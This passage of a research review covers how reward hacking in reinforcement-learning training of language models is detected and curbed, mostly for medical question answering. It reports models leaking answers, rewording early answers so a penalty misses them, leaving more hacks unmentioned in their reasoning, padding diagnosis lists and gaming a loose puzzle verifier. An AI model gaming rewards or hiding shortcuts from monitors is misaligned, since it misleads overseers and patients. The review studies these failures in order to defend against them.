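Readers can see when a reply skips the reasoning, but a shortcut is harder to notice when the model writes a plausible argument for an answer it got some other way. Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) for such cases. It measures how much of the reasoning trace the model needs before it can earn the reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated collection of coding examples.

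The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a reply and cut its reasoning trace at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, close the think tag and open the answer tag, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers and average their rewards. In the mathematics tests, the researchers sampled five.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace that the model kept, and calculate the area under the curve (AUC).
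5. Compare this area with the average for the model before reinforcement learning. A higher score suggests a shortcut.

This invented example uses the question about a bladder infection in pregnancy, where the right answer is E, nitrofurantoin. Each entry is the share of five forced answers that are right. The forced tags make the format valid, so this share is also the average reward.

| Reply | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
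|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out unsafe drugs, then chooses E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Guesses E in the first sentence, then defends it | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Rules out unsafe drugs, but could answer E from the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

For the first row, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.50. If the average before training was 0.55, TRACE would flag the guess and pass the reply that needed its reasoning. It would also flag the last reply, even though the model exploited nothing and the question was just easy for it. The value at 0% helps distinguish the two flagged replies. The guess starts at 0.2, close to chance for a question with six options, and jumps as soon as the answer appears in the text.

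Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads the trace and judges whether the reply is a hack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks with leaked answers. In the mathematics tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. They counted a reply as a hack if the model was right when the prompt contained the correct number but wrong when it contained a false one. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

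| Task | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

These tests suit TRACE because a leaked answer lets the model respond correctly almost at once to problems that otherwise require substantial reasoning. A multiple-choice test was less favourable to TRACE. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic questions from a law school admission test and looked for correct answers with faulty reasoning. TRACE had an F1 of about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor.

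Their own method reached about 0.8. It calculates how training on each reply would change the model's parameters, sorts the replies into two groups by the direction of that change, and labels each group based on 16 inspected examples. Unlike TRACE, it needs access to the model's parameters and a little labelling. The labels treated as correct in this test came from GPT-5's judgement of the reasoning, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5.

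TRACE also needs the correct answer to every question. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Self-Commitment Latency* by comparing the forced answers with the model's own final answer. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 mathematics problems, with and without the answer as a hint. Without the hint, the model typically needed 73% of its trace before at least four of five forced answers matched its final one, compared with 3% with the hint. On some easy problems the answers matched early with or without the hint, so this version can't distinguish a shortcut from an easy question either.

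### When an early correct answer is innocent

Easy questions are a serious problem for TRACE in medicine, because many exam questions test recall. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, the early answers often matched the final ones from the start of the trace. On difficult graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. Model size also mattered. When the researchers tried to predict a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answer from its internal activity, they did little better than chance early in the trace, even on the general-knowledge questions. An early correct answer to a hard question is therefore more suspicious in a 3-billion-parameter model than in a very large one.

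Early answers are also common in medical models that nobody suspects of this kind of hacking. Xu and colleagues cut traces to 25%, 50% or 75% of their steps and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same after at least one cut. The share was 78% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. The measure is lenient, since an answer counts even if it stays the same only when 75% of the steps are kept. Still, if most answers stay the same before any training with rewards, TRACE can detect only a small increase.

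Memorised answers cause the same confusion. Med-RLVR's model saw its training questions ten times, so it may be able to answer many of them without a reasoning trace. TRACE should therefore run on held-out questions. Comparing each question's score before and after training also helps, as does reporting easy and hard questions separately. A rise in score on questions the base model could not answer directly is much better evidence of a shortcut than a high average score.

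Editing the question is a check that doesn't depend on timing. Xu and colleagues changed clinical details, for example by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or reversing a reported symptom, and asked the models to reason again. Across 11 models, in 72.9% of cases the new detail did not appear in the trace and the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, because two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible after almost all the edits. A trace that repeats the original details is stronger evidence that the model didn't use the edited ones.

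## Changing the reward or the questions to stop it

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the reward, and neither stopped the hacking. When they penalised wrong answers, which had previously earned 0, accuracy fell slightly and answer leakage became more common. They also penalised replies that gave the answer early in the reasoning trace, but the model learned to word early answers differently.

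The paper doesn't explain why penalising wrong answers backfired or give the size of the penalty. If it was −1, a wrong answer in the right format earned the same reward as a reply with no tags, so the format no longer affected the reward when the model answered wrongly. The penalty should still have favoured reasoning if reasoning helped. In the earlier example, with 50% accuracy after reasoning and 48% without, a reward of −1 for wrong answers doubles the advantage of reasoning from 0.02 to 0.04. Perhaps reasoning lowered the model's accuracy, in which case the penalty would have doubled the advantage of answering directly. The wider range of rewards also weakened the penalty for drifting from the base model relative to the rewards, which may have made new habits easier to learn.

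The other failure is easier to understand, because "The correct answer is C" can be paraphrased in many ways and training favours any paraphrase that the detector misses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a small training run that penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

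Zhang and colleagues suggest some remedies they did not test: a larger or more capable base model, supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and a penalty for very short traces. The penalty would be easy to add, but a model could avoid it by writing filler.

### Penalties for two kinds of hacking

Bin Tarek and Beheshti combined the reward for a right answer with one penalty for giving the answer without reasoning and another for reasoning outside the think tags:

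$$R_{\text{total}} = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

*R*_binary is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition gives no value for right answers in the wrong format, such as the cystic-duct reply from Med-RLVR.

To calculate *P*_answer, a small neural network converts the whole reasoning trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program compares this list with the lists for telltale phrases, such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". If the highest similarity is above a threshold, that similarity is the penalty. *P*_structural is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the think tag. Bin Tarek and Beheshti tried limits from 5 to 50 words.

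If the eye-drops reply has a similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, its reward falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. A model that always answered this way and was right 48% of the time would average 0.48 − 0.35 = 0.13, far below the 0.50 it could get by reasoning. The penalty is large enough to discourage direct answers if the detector catches them.

It may miss many of them because the program compares the whole trace. An answer in the first sentence could have little effect on the similarity if 150 words of explanation follow. The list also includes "We can conclude the answer is", which could just as well end a genuine argument.

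Bin Tarek and Beheshti tested the method on instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 four-option MedQA questions and evaluated them on 200 questions from each test set. The table gives the share of replies that their detector flagged.

| Hacking rate | Original model | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
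| Qwen, MedQA | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama, MedQA | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about 3 to 5 percentage points. Qwen's 18-point fall on MedQA is much too large to be sampling error, but Llama's 4-point rise on MMLU-Pro could easily be. Llama's accuracy on the same questions fell from 20% to 15%, which could also be chance.

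The "hacking rate" is also a poor measure of reward hacking. The original Qwen model had a rate of 60% before any training with this reward. Its accuracy on MedQA was 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably had no readable answer. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

The same detector set the penalties and measured the result. If the model had learned to leak answers in phrases the detector didn't recognise, as Med-RLVR's model did, the measured rate would have fallen anyway. A separate breakdown suggests that there was little answer leaking for the penalty to reduce. Without the penalties, at most 1% of replies triggered the phrase detector, while 13% had too much text before the think tag. With them, the figures were 0% and 2%, so almost all the improvement was a reduction in misplaced reasoning.

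Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked two other models, GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, to grade replies to 50 questions. The correlation between the two models' scores for reward hacking was 0.00 for replies from the Llama model trained with penalties and −0.12 for replies from the one trained without. For answer leakage it was 0.00 for both. With so little agreement, these scores can't confirm that hacking fell. Human participants preferred replies from the penalised Llama model to those from the original, but they did not compare it with the model trained without penalties.

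### Making the wrong options harder to dismiss

Another approach is to change the questions so that shortcuts work less often. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), Guo, Ge and colleagues studied distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. A weak distractor is easy to rule out without solving the problem. For example, if insulin and aspirin replaced two of the antibiotics in the bladder-infection question, a model could more easily find nitrofurantoin without considering the pregnancy.

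Guo and colleagues estimate how often such shortcuts lead to a spurious reward. With their symbol for guessing changed to *g*, the formula is

$$P_{\text{spurious}} = P_{\text{flawed}} \times \left[(1-g)\,s + \frac{g}{n}\right]$$

*P*_flawed is the probability of flawed reasoning, *g* is the weight given to random guessing, and *n* is the number of options. The remaining weight goes to *s*, the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite flawed reasoning. Weak distractors make *s* larger.

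Suppose 60% of replies contain flawed reasoning, *g* is 0.5, and each question has five options. With weak distractors and *s* = 0.5, the spurious-reward rate is 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.21. Using ten options lowers the rate only to 0.18. Keeping five options but using stronger distractors that reduce *s* to 0.1 lowers it to 0.09.

Guo and colleagues tested how the number of answer options affects training by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Pro questions with two to ten options. Llama scored 58.61% on ten-option questions after training on ten options and 52.44% after training on two, but training on two gave the better score on two-option questions (80.27% against 76.98%). After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often even when ten options were available. A similar mismatch between the number of options in training and testing may have lowered Med-RLVR's accuracy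 on MMLU-Pro.

Guo and colleagues then tested distractor strength on two-option questions. For each question, they sampled eight answers from a model and ranked the distractors by how often it chose them. Training Qwen2-7B with only the weakest distractor gave 39.87% accuracy on ten-option questions, compared with 46.66% for a random distractor and 46.98% for the strongest. The model trained with weak distractors also wrote shorter replies and soon answered many questions correctly every time. These results support the idea that easy options encourage models to skip reasoning, although the researchers did not count answer leakage separately.

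Their method for strengthening the options, Iterative Distractor Curation, works in rounds. A language model proposes new distractors, and the model to be trained answers the question several times. The program keeps any distractor that the model chooses at least once. Once it has enough of these, a new candidate replaces the weakest only if it is stronger. After seven rounds, the program chooses the set with the most effective distractors, breaking ties in favour of the set that produces the most wrong answers. This took about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 MedQA questions, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training.

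On MedQA, the curated distractors reduced the spurious-reward rate from 0.260 to 0.110. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the reasoning was sound, and people checked its judgements. With a sample of 200 pairs of replies, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary RLVR and with three ways of making the questions open-ended: removing the options from every question, removing them only where the question still makes sense without them, and having a language model rewrite the question. The averages below cover five medical tests.

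| Average accuracy | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed where possible | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Curated distractors beat ordinary RLVR by 1.7 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. Guo and colleagues also report averages over three training runs, but the averages labelled as ordinary RLVR, 39.33% and 48.59%, are almost identical to the scores before RLVR in the main results. These averages therefore don't clearly confirm the advantage over ordinary RLVR.

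Stronger distractors can also introduce errors. The program rejects a distractor that means the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". In a check of 5,000 questions, 222 had at least one such candidate. But the program doesn't catch a different answer that is also medically defensible. For example, if the right answer for a bladder infection in pregnancy is nitrofurantoin, the program would accept cefalexin, another antibiotic, as a distractor because it is a different drug, even though it can also treat the infection. The method favours distractors that the model often chooses, so it may even favour defensible ones. Clinicians should check a sample of the new options before anyone trains on them.

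Even with perfect distractors, a correct letter would still earn a reward of 1 without any reasoning, so harder distractors can only make reasoning more useful. For example, if they cut accuracy from 48% to 38% for direct answers but only from 50% to 48% after reasoning, the advantage of reasoning in average reward grows from 0.02 to 0.10. Harder distractors won't make the model reason if reasoning doesn't help it answer correctly.

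### Free-text answers and their own hacks

Removing the options makes guessing harder, but someone or something must then decide whether a free-text answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), Hua, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 959 pathology cases. The model listed possible diagnoses and requested tests, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as the verifier. The reward was higher when the right diagnosis appeared earlier and the list was shorter. For a right diagnosis at position *i* in a list of length *L*, it was

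$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The setting τ controls how quickly the reward falls as the right diagnosis moves down the list. At 0.8, the value for cases without test results, the right diagnosis earns about 0.71 if it is first on a list of five and 0.20 if it is second. Adding five more diseases to the end lowers the first-place reward by about 0.001, so a model loses almost no reward by padding the list.

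The model learned to pad its list for every case with rare diseases, and these occasionally matched the right diagnosis. It also gave diagnoses so vague that they fitted many diseases, and the verifier tended to accept them.

Hua and colleagues responded by adding a penalty of 0.3 and two new instructions for the verifier. The first told it to look for contradictions with the case or with basic medical knowledge, such as a diagnosis that is impossible for a patient of that sex. The second told it to treat the model's diagnosis as too vague if it also matched most of the diagnoses that doctors had considered and rejected in the original report. Only 384 of the 959 cases listed rejected diagnoses, so the verifier could not use this check on the other 60%.

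The trained model included the right diagnosis in its initial list in 64.8% of test cases, compared with 49.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B without this training. But Hua and colleagues did not train a version without the hacking penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Free-text answers avoid the problem of lucky guesses, but they depend on a verifier that can make mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that Hua and colleagues also tried made serious counting errors and wrong judgements.

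### Rewarding the reasoning itself

The rewards described so far depend mainly on the final answer. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, instead scored each step of the reasoning. Their method, PROSE, uses a process reward model, a neural network that estimates the probability that each step is correct. The reward is the lowest of these probabilities, or 0 if the reply has no readable answer. PROSE uses no answer labels and trains on the test questions themselves.

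Rewarding the lowest step score prevents one kind of padding, in which the model adds harmless steps to raise its average. Suppose a trace has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Adding five harmless steps that score 0.95 raises the mean from 0.67 to 0.84, but the minimum stays at 0.2. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the mean on MedQA, the reward approached its maximum of 1 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the original model's. When they rewarded the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

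Across four sets of medical questions, PROSE raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 74.0%. Training the model to agree with its own most common answer raised it to 67.1%. After training on MedQA, the PROSE model improved on two other datasets, from 55.0% to 56.1% and from 65.7% to 72.3%. Fan and colleagues count the four-option version of MedQA as a third unseen dataset, but it has the same questions with one option removed.

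PROSE may not suit a model as small as Med-RLVR's, which has 3 billion parameters. It did better than using the process reward model to choose the best of 16 replies when the Qwen3 model had 4 billion parameters (73.4% to 68.5%), but worse when the model had 1.7 billion (61.4% to 63.3%).

PROSE also brings back the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek's researchers to avoid neural reward models. Using the minimum step score may even encourage the model to skip reasoning, since every extra step is another chance of a low score. Fan and colleagues don't report trace lengths, so tracking them and reading samples would help anyone using the method check for this.

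### When a stricter verifier works

Fixing the verifier can remove a shortcut on tasks where a program can test the reasoning exactly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A loose verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for every train, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

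The stricter verifier changes the names of the trains and cars, then tests the rule again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an openly published model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. The two verifiers' scores began to diverge at about step 250 for the copy trained with the loose verifier, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the stricter verifier. This is good evidence that the loose verifier caused the shortcut, though the experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model size.

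A medical verifier could make similar changes, such as shuffling the options. That would catch a model that had memorised answer letters, but the eye-drops reply would still pass because it names the right drug. The train puzzles allow a stronger test because the answer is a rule that a program can apply to any set of trains. A program can't apply a medical reasoning trace to another patient because the trace is ordinary prose.

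Checking whether nitrofurantoin suits a particular patient requires medical knowledge about the stage of pregnancy, allergies and the alternatives. Fan and colleagues note that medicine has no symbolic verifier, a program that checks each step by formal rules. They trained their process reward model on judgements based on clinical guidelines and medical literature, but its scores are still estimates. Changing the patient's details doesn't provide an exact test either, because the original answer may still be defensible, as it was after almost all of Xu and colleagues' edits.
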